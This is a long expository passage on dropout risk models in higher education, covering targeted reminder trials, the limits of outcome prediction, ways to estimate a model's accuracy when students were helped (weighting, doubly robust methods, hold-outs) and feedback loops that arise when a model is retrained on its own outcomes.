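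The trial covered students who had not renewed by February. The control group got the college's usual e-mails. The others also got a series of e-mails and texts designed to make them plan a time to file and think about what they would lose if they didn't. One text said that many people finish the form in 30 minutes or less, and another told students where to find free help on campus.

| Year | Students | Share sent reminders | Filed on time without reminders | Filed on time with reminders | Effect in points (95% confidence interval) |
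|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 25,167 | 50% | 37% | 43% | 6.4 (5.2 to 7.6) |
| 2018 | 40,638 | 86% | 38% | 50% | 12.1 (10.6 to 13.5) |

The reminders clearly increased on-time filing on average. Filing on time is related to staying enrolled, but it is a different outcome. Athey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which texts encouraging students to file for aid raised retention into the second year by 14%.

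### Estimating who benefits

Because the university sent the reminders at random, researchers could compare students who got them with similar students who did not. The hidden reasons for helping that complicate Georgia State's advising logs play no part here. What Athey and colleagues wanted to estimate was the conditional average treatment effect,

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

This is the average effect among students with characteristics x, such as age, grades and credits earned. In this trial Y is 1 if the student files on time, so a positive effect is a benefit.

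If x were only a student's sex, the calculation would be one subtraction for each sex. With a dozen characteristics, almost no two students match exactly, so the researchers used a causal forest, a variant of the random forest, to decide which students were similar enough to compare. Each of its 3,000 trees splits students into groups that differ as much as possible in the estimated effect of the reminders, rather than in whether the students file. To estimate the effect for a particular student, the forest weights every other student by how often the two end up in the same group. It then subtracts the weighted filing rate of students without reminders from that of students with them.

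Differences in benefit between groups of students are much harder to estimate than an average benefit. If an analyst splits a trial in half and compares the effects in each half, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall effect, and matching the original precision takes four times as many students. In the 2017 trial, the overall effect had a standard error of 0.6 points, so the difference between halves would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. At the Open University it would be nearly 8 points, making the comparison too imprecise to be useful.

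Even with 25,167 students, the forest's estimates were rough. Athey and colleagues tested them on students whose data the forest had not used. The slope in this test would be 1 if the predicted differences in benefit matched the real ones, and 0 if they were only noise. The slopes ran from 0.55 to 0.79, so the forest found real differences but overestimated their size. Students with above-median predicted benefit gained about 3 to 5 points more than the rest.

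Enrolment explained a good part of this. About 31% of the students in the 2017 trial were no longer enrolled that spring, and the reminders had less effect on them. They could still apply for aid for the following year, but they were less likely to return.

### Scoring a rule nobody has used

A targeting rule uses a student's characteristics to determine whether to send reminders. Athey and colleagues could evaluate any such rule with data from the 2017 trial, without running a new trial. Under a rule that selects half the students, about half of those selected had in fact received reminders, and about half of those not selected had received none. These students got what the rule would have given them. Because the trial assigned reminders at random, their filing rate is a fair estimate of the rate if the rule were applied to everyone.

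Written out, the expected filing rate under a rule π is

E[π(X) · (T/p) · Y + (1 − π(X)) · ((1 − T)/(1 − p)) · Y]

where π(X) is 1 if the rule selects the student, T is 1 if the student actually got reminders, and p is the probability of getting them. The formula drops every student whose treatment differed from what the rule would have chosen. Dividing by p or 1 − p makes up for the students it drops. In 2017 p was one half, so each remaining student counts twice. The researchers used a doubly robust version of this formula, which is less noisy and stays unbiased even if its model of outcomes is wrong, because the trial's design fixes p.

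Athey and colleagues scored each rule by cross-validation with ten groups of students, so that chance patterns would not inflate its score.

They compared rules that rank students by their estimated benefit from reminders with rules that rank them by their predicted chance of filing without reminders. Predicting that chance doesn't require a trial, because a college can fit the prediction to old records. The table shows what would have happened in 2017 if each rule had been used to choose half the students for reminders. Without any reminders, 36.5% would have filed on time.

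| Students who get reminders | Filed on time | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| The half least likely to file | about 38.5% | less than a third |
| A random half | about 39.9% | 50% |
| The half with the highest benefit according to the causal forest | 41.2% | 68% (60 to 77) |
| The half most likely to file | about 41.4% | about 70% |
| The half with the highest benefit according to a simpler model | about 41.7% | 75% (67 to 84) |
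| Everyone | about 43.4% | 100% |

(The figures for the half most likely to file come from subtracting the gain among the other half from the full gain.)

The usual rule, starting with the students who seem to need reminders most, did worse than choosing at random. Reminders raised the on-time application rate by about 4 percentage points in the half of students less likely to apply on time, and by nearly 10 points in the other half. If a college with 10,000 students sent reminders to 5,000 of them, the usual rule would bring about 200 extra on-time applications, random choice about 340, and the best rule about 515.

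The rule that did best used the same prediction as the rule that did worst. It came from a logistic regression,

logit P(Y = 1) = α(x) + βT

where α(x) reflects the student's predicted chance of filing without reminders and β is the effect of the reminders. The model assumes that reminders multiply every student's odds of filing by the same factor. If that factor is 1.3, a student with a 5% chance of filing goes up to 6.4%, one with a 50% chance to 56.5%, and one with a 95% chance to 96.1%. The students in the middle gain most, so the rule puts them first. In the New York data, it put those least likely to file last.

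The simpler model beat the causal forest because it required estimating much less from the trial. It started with the predicted chance of filing, which is easy to estimate, and used the trial mainly to find β. But the forest did best when Athey and colleagues simulated students whose responses varied three times as much.

### How far the New York result reaches

A text message is a weak form of help. It can prompt a student who already means to file to do it that day, but it will not do much for one who has stopped coming to class. Stronger help, such as a grant or a personal adviser, could easily work best for students at high risk. The New York result shows only that a college cannot assume high-risk students gain most from help, not that they generally gain least.

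Athey and colleagues cite research on a company's efforts to keep its customers that found the same result. Targeting the customers most likely to leave did considerably worse than targeting those with the largest estimated response. The proposal to choose schools instead of students in Wisconsin depended on help adding the same number of percentage points to every student's chance of graduating, but the reminders in New York did not help every student equally.

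Targeting had little practical value in this case. The reminders cost little and the researchers found no sign that they discouraged anyone from filing, so the best policy was probably to send them to everyone. Targeting would mainly have spared some students a lot of texts. It matters more when help is expensive, but trials of expensive help tend to have fewer students, which makes the benefit harder to estimate.

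Benefit can be hard to predict even with a huge sample. *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education* reports one of the largest international field experiments in education. The benefits were small and depended on the student and the setting, and state-of-the-art methods for forecasting which intervention would work brought only limited improvements.

### When a perfect prediction is a poor guide to action

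The New York trial had one kind of help, so the only choice was who should get it. An adviser usually has several kinds and must also choose between them. Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, argue that even a perfect prediction of the outcome is a poor basis for that choice.

Their model has a planner, such as a college official, who wants students to return for a second year. Whether a student returns depends on hidden circumstances, such as having to work too many hours or not having learned enough calculus. The planner can measure some things about each student and then change one of these circumstances, for example by giving financial aid or tutoring. Some circumstances, such as the parents' education, help predict whether a student returns, but nobody can change them.

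Liu and colleagues give each measurement two values. Its prediction value is high if the best prediction based on it has few errors. Its action value is how much outcomes improve when the planner uses it to choose the best action for each student, minus the cost of those actions. Midterm grades might have a high prediction value but a low action value, because they reflect many circumstances at once. A bad grade could result from a lack of money or from not knowing enough calculus, and the planner can't tell which from the grade alone.

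They work through a case with two circumstances, money and preparation. Suppose students return only if they have enough of both, and that 20% lack enough money and 20%, independently, lack enough preparation. Out of 1,000 students, 640 have both and return. Another 160 lack only money, 160 lack only preparation, and 40 lack both. The college can give each student a grant or tutoring, but not both, and either costs 30% of what keeping a student is worth to the college. Their formulas give the following results.

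| What the college learns about each student | Accuracy in predicting who returns | Best policy | Students kept | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the student will leave | 100% | Grants for the 360 who will leave | 160 | 52 |
| Whether the student lacks money | 84% | Grants for the 200 who lack money | 160 | 100 |
| Whether the student has money but lacks preparation | 80% | Tutoring for those 160 | 160 | 112 |

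A perfect prediction of who will leave is worth about half as much as knowing who is short of money, because the college wastes 200 of its 360 grants on students who needed tutoring or both tutoring and money. If help cost 0.5 instead of 0.3, the perfect prediction would be worth nothing, because grants for all 360 students would cost more than they gained. The other two measurements would still be worth 60 and 80.

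Liu and colleagues prove a more general version of this for yes-or-no circumstances and outcomes. Predicting the outcome gives the highest action value only if a single action is decisive for improving it. For instance, if every student who leaves does so for lack of money, knowing who will leave is the same as knowing who needs a grant.

The ranking in the table depends on the limit of one action per student. A college that could give both a grant and tutoring to all 360 students who would otherwise leave would keep all of them. If each kind of help cost 0.3 per student, the gain would be 360 − 216 = 144, more than either of the other measurements achieves. At 0.5, the gain would be zero. An outcome prediction is therefore more useful to a college that can afford to give both kinds of help than to one that has to choose between them.

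The model also assumes that the planner knows how circumstances produce the outcome, which colleges mostly don't. It limits how many things the planner can measure, but counts each measurement the same however much work it takes. A college can compute a risk score from records it already has, whereas finding out why a student is struggling takes an interview or a diagnostic test. It could reasonably use the score to choose which students to interview, then decide what to do based on what it learns.

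The argument does fit the Dutch experiment, where Plak and colleagues thought that counsellors might lack guidance on how to respond.

### The case for helping those most at risk

A university may have reasons to help the students at highest risk even if others would gain more. In the New York trial, ranking students by benefit would have sent reminders mainly to those already fairly likely to file. Choosing students this way every year, for every kind of help, could widen the gap between students who are doing well and those who are not. Some people also think a university owes more to the worst off, regardless of the total gain.

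Athey and colleagues accept that a planner may care more about students with poor prospects, and note that a targeting rule can give those students' outcomes more weight. Their estimates imply that an on-time application from the half of students less likely to submit one would have to count more than twice as much as one from the other half to justify sending them the first reminders. Planners may disagree about whether to give it that much weight.

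Need is a weaker reason to give students help when that help doesn't work for them. If tutoring keeps only 5 of 100 high-risk students enrolled, giving them all the tutoring places mostly reassures the college that it has acted. Athey and colleagues suggest using estimates of benefit to find the students who aren't helped by the current support, and then designing something better for them, which in the invented example would be a grant for the high-risk students.

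The practical case for ranking students by risk is that colleges often don't know who would gain most from help. Without a trial, a college has no sound estimate, and a small trial would give it a poor one. If the help is intensive and clearly addresses the reasons high-risk students leave, it is reasonable to start with them. This is less reasonable for mild help such as reminders, where choosing students by lottery might work better.

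### What a high AUC is worth

When students get no extra help, a model with a high AUC lets a college decide whose circumstances to look into first. If the model is also well calibrated, the college can budget for the number of students it will lose. The AUC doesn't measure whether the college's help works, which students it works for, or what kind of help they need.

In New York, ranking students at random (an AUC of 0.5) would have worked better than using the prediction as colleges normally do, to choose the students most at risk. Helping a random half of the students brings half of the gain, while helping the half rated most at risk brings less than a third. A more accurate prediction used in the same way would probably have done even worse, because it would have more reliably picked the students who gained least. Yet the same prediction gave the best rule for choosing students once the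 trial had shown how benefit varied with predicted risk.

A college with a reasonably accurate model will therefore often learn more from a trial than from a better model. If it has tutoring places for only half of its flagged students, it can assign the places by lottery and run a trial without turning away any more students than it otherwise would.

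## Measuring a model's accuracy when some students were helped

A college that has assigned tutoring by lottery can use the results to check both its risk model and its tutoring. Few colleges have such data. Most have records of a year in which staff helped some students and not others, and one accuracy figure that covers all of them. Statisticians have several methods for estimating how accurate the model would have been if nobody had received extra help. Each method works only under certain conditions, and most don't work when a college helps every student above a risk threshold.

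### What published studies report

Research on student risk models is mostly about prediction. In *The efficacy of learning analytics interventions in higher education*, Sønderlund, Hughes and Smith found 689 articles, of which 577 dealt with the variables that predict success and 41 with interventions. Only 11 met their criteria as evaluations of whether an intervention worked, and these were generally of moderate quality. One of the 11 was Purdue's study of Course Signals, and the review repeats that study's disputed retention finding.

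*A survey on predicting at-risk students through learning analytics* (Li, Wong and Liu, 2024) covers 233 articles. Of these, 155 reported the share of correct predictions, 123 reported recall and only 47 reported the AUC. The survey lists each study's data, target, technique and accuracy measures, but not whether anyone had helped the students. Many of the studies probably used records from before any model was in use. That makes the problem smaller, but ordinary advising still affects those outcomes.

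Medical studies have a similar gap. The review *Treatment use in prognostic model research* found that researchers predicting heart disease and stroke often gave too little detail about treatment for readers to judge its effect on accuracy. It recommends recording treatment both at the start of a study and during follow-up. A college could do the same by logging which students staff contacted, when and why.

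### A model checked on students who had received an e-mail

*Learning Analytics for Early Identification of At-Risk Students and Feedback Intervention* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in live use at an Australian university. The team fitted the model to 1,003 students who took an introductory programming course in 2022, then applied it to the 1,599 who took it in 2023. It flagged 239 students in week 5 as likely to fail, and a version with more data flagged 252 in week 8. The study had no control group, and every flagged student got an e-mail that gave their weekly hours online, listed the activities they had not opened and invited them to contact the teaching team.

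The abstract gives an AUC above 0.8 for the 2023 students, but the detailed results give 0.72 for week 5 and 0.78 for week 8. (Models trained and tested within a single semester reached 0.96 to 0.98.) Of the students flagged in week 5, 42% failed the course. Every flagged student had received an e-mail, so this failure rate may differ from what it would have been without the e-mail. The AUC has the same problem, which Dai and colleagues do not discuss.

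The e-mails can't explain most of the model's errors, though. About 100 of the 239 students flagged in week 5 failed. They were 35% of all the students who failed, so nearly 190 others failed without a flag that week. If the e-mails rescued every flagged student who passed, the model's precision without e-mails would have been 100%, but its recall would still have been only 56% (239 of about 426 failures).

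The real effect was probably far smaller. Within two weeks of the first e-mail, 32% of the flagged students had opened at least one activity they had missed, and some would have done so anyway. Dai and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found no significant effect on dropout from e-mailing students. The model's precision without the e-mails was therefore probably not much above 42%. If the university had given flagged students a personal tutor instead, the same figures would be much harder to interpret.

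### Tossing a coin for help

In the example of 1,000 students, the model gives 200 students a 50% risk of leaving and the other 800 a 5% risk, and help halves a student's risk. Suppose the college tosses a coin for each flagged student and helps 100 of the 200. Then 25 of the helped students leave, along with 50 of the flagged students who got no help and 40 of the other 800.

| Students the analyst counts | Precision | Recall | AUC |
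|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 37.5% | 65% | 0.76 |
| Only the 900 without help | 50% | 56% | 0.75 |
| The 900 without help, with each flagged student counted twice | 50% | 71% | 0.80 |
| All 1,000, if nobody had received help | 50% | 71% | 0.80 |

Dropping the helped students corrects the precision, because the coin flip that decided who got help made the two halves of the flagged group alike. But it makes recall too low, since it removes half of the flagged students and none of the others. Counting each remaining flagged student twice makes up for those removed and gives the right answer on every measure.

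As in the analysis of the New York reminders, the weight is 1 divided by a probability, which here is the student's chance of going without help. The weight is 2 for each flagged student and 1 for each of the other 800, who never get help. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting.

### When staff choose whom to help

Weighting can also work when help isn't assigned by coin flip, if the analyst can estimate each student's chance of getting help. Suppose that 100 of the 200 flagged students just failed a midterm and would each have a 70% chance of dropping out without help, while the other 100 passed and would each have a 30% chance. The model's score of 50% is right on average. Staff help 80 of the students who failed and 20 of those who passed.

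Of the 100 flagged students who got no help, 14 of the 20 who failed the exam leave, as do 24 of the 80 who passed, for a dropout rate of 38%. An analyst who excluded the helped students and used this rate would think the model had overstated the risk. This is selection bias, because the students without help were at lower risk to begin with. Weighting corrects it by counting each unhelped student who failed the exam as 5 students (1/0.2) and each who passed as 1.25 (1/0.8). The weighted number of leavers is then 14 × 5 + 24 × 1.25 = 100 out of 200, which is the correct 50%.

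This works only if the college's records include the exam result. Otherwise the analyst would give every flagged student a weight of 2, and the answer would stay at 38%. Advisers often act on information that no database contains, as Georgia State's did. The method also needs overlap, because if staff had helped all 100 students who failed the exam, no unhelped student would be left to represent them.

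In *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) used simulated patients to measure how badly these methods can fail. Their model had a true AUC of 0.67. Half of the patients received a treatment that halved their odds of a bad outcome, and the researchers varied how doctors chose those patients. The table shows the average AUC over 10,000 simulations.

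| Who got treatment | Count everyone | Drop treated patients | Drop treated patients and weight the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| More often patients at higher risk | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Nearly all patients with a risk above 18% | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

With a near-strict threshold, weighting did worse than ignoring the treatment. Its results also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.15 compared with 0.05 in the row above. Hardly any patients above the threshold had gone untreated, so those few had very large weights and the result depended on their outcomes.

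A hidden factor can distort measured accuracy even more. In one simulation, an unrecorded factor strongly affected the outcome, and patients at higher risk were more likely to get treatment. The model was accurate, so the correct ratio of observed to predicted bad outcomes was 100%. The ratio was 76% when the researchers counted all patients, 39% when they dropped the treated patients, and 38% when they used weighting. Both corrections made the model look much worse than no correction did.

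### Why a strict threshold leaves nothing to compare

Under a strict threshold, every flagged student gets help. Their chance of going without it is zero, so their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. More data would not solve this, because any additional flagged students would all have been helped too. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) point out in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that hospitals often follow such rules, for example by offering extra care to every patient whose readmission score is above 10.

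Colleges rarely reach every student they flag. Some flagged students never answer the phone, but they may differ from those who do in ways that affect whether they leave. A better comparison group is the flagged students whom staff didn't have time to contact. If staff worked through the list alphabetically, these students should be much like the rest. If staff started with the highest scores, these students will be the ones just above the threshold, and the college will not learn how the riskiest students fare without help.

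### Doubly robust estimates of accuracy

Instead of weighting, an analyst can fit a model to the unhelped students, use it to predict who would leave without help, and fill in a predicted outcome for everyone. Coston and colleagues combine the two methods. For each student they calculate

ŝ₀(X) + (1 − T)/(1 − π(X)) · (Y − ŝ₀(X))

where ŝ₀(X) is the predicted chance of leaving without help, π(X) is the estimated chance of getting help, T is 1 for a student who got help, and Y is 1 for a student who left. For a helped student, only the prediction remains. For an unhelped student, the formula adds the weighted difference between what happened and what the model predicted. The average over all flagged students estimates the precision without help. The total for flagged students divided by the total for all students estimates the recall.

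This is a doubly robust method, like those used at Massey and in New York, so it allows for one of its two models to be wrong. Of the 100 flagged students who failed the midterm, 70 would leave without help. Suppose the outcome model puts their risk at 40%, predicting only 40 leavers. The 20 unhelped students left at a rate 30 points higher than that, and each has a weight of 5, which adds 20 × 5 × 0.3 = 30 and gives the correct total of 70. If the outcome model is right, its errors average zero, so wrong weights don't matter. If both are wrong, with a predicted risk of 40% and weights of 2 instead of 5, the estimate is 52.

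Coston and colleagues tried the method on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide whether to investigate each call, and the outcome is whether the hotline receives another referral within six months. The researchers compared an ordinary model fitted to all the calls with one fitted only to the calls that staff did not investigate. The ordinary model was better when judged by recorded outcomes, and the two were about equal on the calls without an investigation. The second model was better at both ranking and calibration according to the doubly robust estimates.

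Nobody knows the true answer for these calls, so the researchers tested whether the models gave high scores to children whom social workers later placed outside their homes. The model of risk without an investigation predicted these placements with an AUC of 0.62, while the ordinary model's AUC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. This supports the doubly robust result, assuming that social workers are reasonable judges of risk.

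The extra evidence matters because the formula favours the model that won. Coston and colleagues used that model as ŝ₀(X), so for every investigated call the formula compared the model's prediction with itself. Corrections come only from similar calls that staff did not investigate. If there are few of those, the model's measured accuracy depends mostly on its own predictions.

The researchers suggest leaving out cases that were almost certain to receive treatment, since staff don't need a risk score to decide those. That is reasonable for a call that staff would investigate regardless of its score. But in a college where the score triggers the help, this would exclude every flagged student, making it impossible to measure the model's precision.

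Ignoring help can also make an accurate model look unfair. In an example from Coston and colleagues, a school tutors only boys because the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, and everyone who gets tutoring passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without tutoring will seem to raise more false alarms for boys. This could partly explain Wisconsin's racial gap in false alarms if schools helped some groups more than others, but help there probably changed too few outcomes to account for much of the gap.

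### Comparing advisers who help different numbers of students

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method for bail decisions called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more defendants than others. A college can adapt it to students if some advisers help fewer students than others and the college assigns students to advisers at random.

Suppose one adviser helps 10 of 100 students and a colleague helps 20 of 100. The model picks the 10 students with the highest predicted risk from the 90 the first adviser did not help, and the analyst sets them aside as if they too had been helped. If fewer of the remaining 80 dropped out than of the 80 the colleague did not help, the model did better than the colleague at choosing whom to help.

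Unlike weighting, contraction doesn't require the analyst to know why the first adviser helped those 10 students. But it estimates only how many leavers the model would miss, not its precision. It also takes the first adviser's 10 choices as given. If the model would not have chosen some of those students, nobody knows what would have happened to them without help. And if all advisers follow the same threshold, none of them helps fewer students than the others would, so contraction can't be used.

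### Working out a range

A college that can't meet any of these conditions can still calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose it helps all 200 flagged students, 50 of them leave, and it assumes only that help never makes a student leave. Without help, between 50 and 200 of them would have left. The model's precision is therefore between 25% and 100%, and its recall between 56% and 83%.

The range for recall is narrow enough to be useful, as it was for the Australian programming course. The college needs another assumption to narrow the range for precision. If it assumes, based on trials elsewhere, that this kind of help at most halves the risk, precision is between 25% and 50% and recall is between 56% and 71%. These ranges are only as reliable as the evidence from those trials.

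Similar limits apply to a model that a college is considering buying. D'Amour explains that data from two systems in live use can provide an estimate of the difference between them, but may provide only a range for a system that nobody has used yet.

### Pausing the help or holding some students out

The most direct way to find out what happens to students without help is to stop helping them for a term. Chen and colleagues note that this is hard in practice, because the organisation would have to furlough an established programme's staff or move them to other work. A pause also denies help to everyone, including the students who would gain most.

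A random hold-out is a small group, chosen by lottery, for whom staff take no action on the score. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose hold-outs for keeping medical risk scores up to date, but a college could also use one to check a score's accuracy. They stress that the hold-out has to be set up deliberately. Patients who had a score and happened to go untreated can't replace it, because doctors may have had reasons not to treat them.

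Held-out students would still get the college's ordinary support, including any help they ask for. Staff should not see their scores, since an adviser who knew a student had a high score might call anyway.

A hold-out has to be fairly large to be useful. If the college holds out 10% of its 200 flagged students and 10 of those 20 leave, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from about 28% to 72%. With 100 held-out students, half of whom leave, it would run from 40% to 60%. A small college could reach 100 by holding out 20 students a year for five years, if the model and the students did not change much.

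Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worked out how the best size for a hold-out depends on the number of people the score serves. Each held-out person loses the benefit of the score, but a larger hold-out makes the next version of the score more accurate for everyone else. Suppose the hold-out has *n* people, the whole population has *N*, and the cost of inaccuracy to each person falls in proportion to 1/√*n*. The total cost is then roughly

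*an* + *bN*/√*n*

where *a* is the cost of holding out one person and *b* reflects how much inaccuracy matters. This is lowest when *n* is proportional to *N*^(2/3), and the total cost then grows at the same rate, which matches the rate the researchers prove. A university with eight times as many students as another should therefore hold out four times as many, or half the share. Hold-outs are relatively cheap for a large university or a state system, and relatively expensive for a small college.

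### Using both halves of a trial

A randomised trial already contains a hold-out, its control group. The standard approach is to check the model on that group alone, which gives an unbiased result but discards the data on everyone who got help. Chen and colleagues studied whether an analyst could use those data too.

The obvious way is to calculate the AUC separately for each group and take the average, weighted by the size of the groups. Chen and colleagues show that the expected result is

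estimated AUC = true AUC − αδ + βσ

with

α = πτ(1 − μ₀ − μ₁) / (μ₁(1 − μ₁)) and β = π / (μ₁(1 − μ₁))

Here π is the share of people in the treatment group, μ₀ and μ₁ are the shares who have the bad outcome without and with help, and τ is μ₁ − μ₀. The true AUC, which measures the model's accuracy without help, is 0.5 + δ. The most important term is σ, the covariance between a person's position in the model's ranking and the effect of help on that person. Preventing a bad outcome counts as a negative effect, so σ is negative when help does most for the people the model ranks as riskiest.

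For the example, suppose the college randomly divides all 1,000 students into two equal groups and helps the flagged students in one of them. Then μ₀ is 0.14, μ₁ is 0.09 and σ is −0.02. The formula gives 0.80 + 0.07 − 0.12 = 0.75. This is also the average of the AUC with no help (0.80) and the AUC when all flagged students get help (0.70). (Pooling the students gave 0.76 in the earlier table because it also compares students who got help with students who didn't.)

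The size of this error depends on σ, which differs between models, so the error can change which model ranks first. Suppose 100 students have a 60% risk of dropping out, which tutoring cuts to 20%. Another 100 have a 50% risk and the other 800 have a 5% risk, and tutoring changes neither. One model flags the first 100 students and another flags the second 100. A trial offers tutoring to a random half of all students.

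| Students the model flags | AUC without tutoring | AUC with tutoring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 whom tutoring helps | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| The 100 whom tutoring doesn't help | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

A college that chose between the models by the average would reject the better predictor, which is also the one that identifies the students whom tutoring can keep enrolled.

Chen and colleagues give the exact condition for this mistake. If model 1 has the higher estimated AUC, it is really the worse model when

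estimated AUC₁ − estimated AUC₂ < β(σ₁ − σ₂)

In the example, the apparent lead of 0.057 is smaller than the right-hand side, which is 0.102. (The theorem as printed has the inequality the wrong way round and δ in place of σ. The proof has the correct version.)

Their solution, nuisance parameter weighting, estimates in two ways what the treatment group's outcomes would have been without help, and averages the results. The first way uses the control group to estimate each treated person's risk without help. Someone with an estimated risk of 30% then counts as 0.3 of a person who had the bad outcome and 0.7 of a person who did not. The second takes the treated people's recorded outcomes and removes the effect of help, using an estimate of how much help changed each person's risk. The method then combines the corrected AUC for the treatment group with the ordinary AUC for the control group.

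Chen and colleagues tested this on laboratory results for 15,806 urinary infections. The laboratory had tested each infection against two antibiotics, so the researchers knew both outcomes for every patient and could assign one of the antibiotics at random as the "treatment". With samples of up to 1,000 patients, their method ranked 31 models more accurately than using the control group alone. The simple average was less accurate than using the control group alone.

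They also used a real trial at a Michigan hospital, which randomly assigned 1,518 discharged patients to receive follow-up phone calls or not. The hospital wanted to know whether a new model predicted readmission better than the score it already used. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the standard approach needed more than 1,000 patients, of whom 423 were controls. The simple average needed about 500 and the new method about 200.

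The new method needed 200 recorded outcomes to match the standard approach with 423, so using the treatment group cannot explain the whole gain. Much of it probably comes from replacing yes-or-no outcomes with estimated risks, which vary less by chance. If those estimates share the errors of one of the models being compared, the method will favour that model. Chen and colleagues warn users to check the quality of the estimates first, but they report only how often the method detects a real difference, not how often it finds one between two equally good models. Until someone measures that false-positive rate, a college should report the control-group result alongside the new one.

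### Whether it is fair to withhold help

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it is often unethical not to have a hold-out. A hold-out limits the harm from poor predictions to the people in it, while the alternatives they consider leave everyone with a less accurate score. The argument is strong when a model guides decisions about many people for years, but it is weaker for the people in the hold-out, who bear the harm this year while others get most of the benefit later.

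The harm from holding students out depends on how well the help works. In the example, holding out 20 flagged students means 10 of them leave instead of 5. Five extra departures a year is a serious harm, and a college should accept it only if it would act on what it learned. If the help has no effect, the hold-out doesn't harm the students and could save the college from funding the help indefinitely. The trial of advising at eleven universities and the Dutch counselling experiment found no overall benefit, so a college can't assume that its own programme works.

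A student who is in danger or has lost their housing needs help whatever the study design, and that help should never be assigned by lottery. A college can reasonably withhold the extra contact that the score would have triggered.

Consent is a harder problem. The Michigan researchers did not ask patients for consent because the university's review board classed the trial as quality improvement of an existing service rather than research on human subjects. A college could probably make the same case for advising calls. But students in Wisconsin objected to scores they had never heard of, and they might object even more to learning that a lottery had decided who got a call. A college could at least announce the lottery in advance and explain the reason for it.

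Randomising is easiest to justify when places are scarce, because a lottery then turns away no more students than any other way of filling them. If the college has 100 tutoring places for 200 flagged students, giving the places to the first who reply favours those who check their e-mail, and is not obviously fairer than a lottery.

If staff know who would benefit most, a lottery prevents fewer dropouts than giving those students the places directly. Suppose again that half of the flagged students failed the midterm and that tutoring halves everyone's risk. Giving all 100 places to students who failed would prevent 35 dropouts, while an equal lottery would prevent 25. A lottery that gives students who failed an 80% chance of a place and those who passed a 20% chance would prevent 31.

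Every student then has some chance of going without help, so there is overlap. The college set the chances itself, so it knows the correct weights and no private information can distort them. However, the estimate of the model's precision would be less certain, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with 9 under an equal lottery.

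## Retraining a model on the results of its own use

A lottery can show a college how accurate its present model is, but the college will eventually want a new one, because courses, fees and students change and a model fitted to old records goes out of date. If the college fits a new model to its latest records, those records will include the effects of the help that the old model prompted. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call this "naive" updating. They compare it to influenza vaccination. A high estimated risk leads to widespread vaccination, the risk then looks low, and someone who sees only the new figures might conclude that nobody needs the vaccine.

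### How a flag can switch itself off

In the example of 1,000 students, 200 have a 50% risk of leaving, and help halves that risk. Suppose the college flags and helps every student with a predicted risk of 30% or more, and fits a new model each year to the previous year's records.

| Year | Predicted risk for the 200 students | Do they get help? | Share who leave | Number who leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
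| 1 | 50% | Yes | 25% | 50 |
| 2 | 25% | No | 50% | 100 |
| 3 | 50% | Yes | 25% | 50 |
| 4 | 25% | No | 50% | 100 |

Each model's prediction matches the previous year's dropout rate but is off by 25 percentage points for the year in which it is used. On average, 75 of these students leave each year. If the college had kept its first model, only 50 would have left each year, although that model would have kept overstating their risk.

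No single predicted dropout rate for this group can be correct. If the model predicts 30% or more, the students get help and 25% of them leave, but if it predicts less than 30%, they get no help and 50% leave.

The cycle occurs only when the threshold is above the students' risk with help and no higher than their risk without it. At a threshold of 20%, the group would stay flagged, and a prediction of 25% would be right every year. At 60%, the group would never get help, and a prediction of 50% would be right every year. More effective help makes the cycle more likely because it widens the range of thresholds that produce it.

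A college can avoid the cycle here by flagging the 200 students with the highest scores, whatever those scores are. Even with a recorded risk of 25%, the helped group ranks above the other 800 students, whose risk is 5%. But ranking fails if another group's risk is nearly as high. Suppose a second group of 200 has a 40% risk, which help would also halve, and the college can help only 200 students. It helps the first group, whose recorded risk falls to 25%, so the next model ranks the second group higher. Help then alternates between the two groups. This does less harm than the first cycle, since 130 students from the two groups leave in one year and 140 in the next.

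Real models use many characteristics, so the damage may be harder to see. Liley and colleagues give the example of a drug that raises the risk of an emergency hospital admission. Doctors see the high scores and take patients off the drug, so a new model underestimates the drug's danger. Similarly, if a college tutors students who fail a midterm, its next model will give that failure too little weight.

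### Stable models and optimal models

The general theory comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020). They write θ for a model's settings, such as its weights, and D(θ) for the distribution of records and outcomes that results from using that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same whichever model is used. In the example, θ is the predicted risk for the 200 students. If θ is 50%, D(θ) is a population in which 25% of students leave.

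A loss function ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts the record Z of one student. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would fit the data it produces any better:

θ* = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

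Retraining, which the theory calls repeated risk minimisation, picks each new model to fit the data produced by the last one:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Retraining a stable model gives the same model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains that a college can check for stability using only the data its current model produced, but to check for optimality it would have to know what data every other possible model would produce.

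No prediction for the 200 students is stable, but if the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, the optimal prediction is exactly 30%, the lowest that still brings help. With that help, 25% of the students leave, so the prediction is 5 points too high. Retraining would replace it with 25%, which is too low to bring help, and the cycle would start again.

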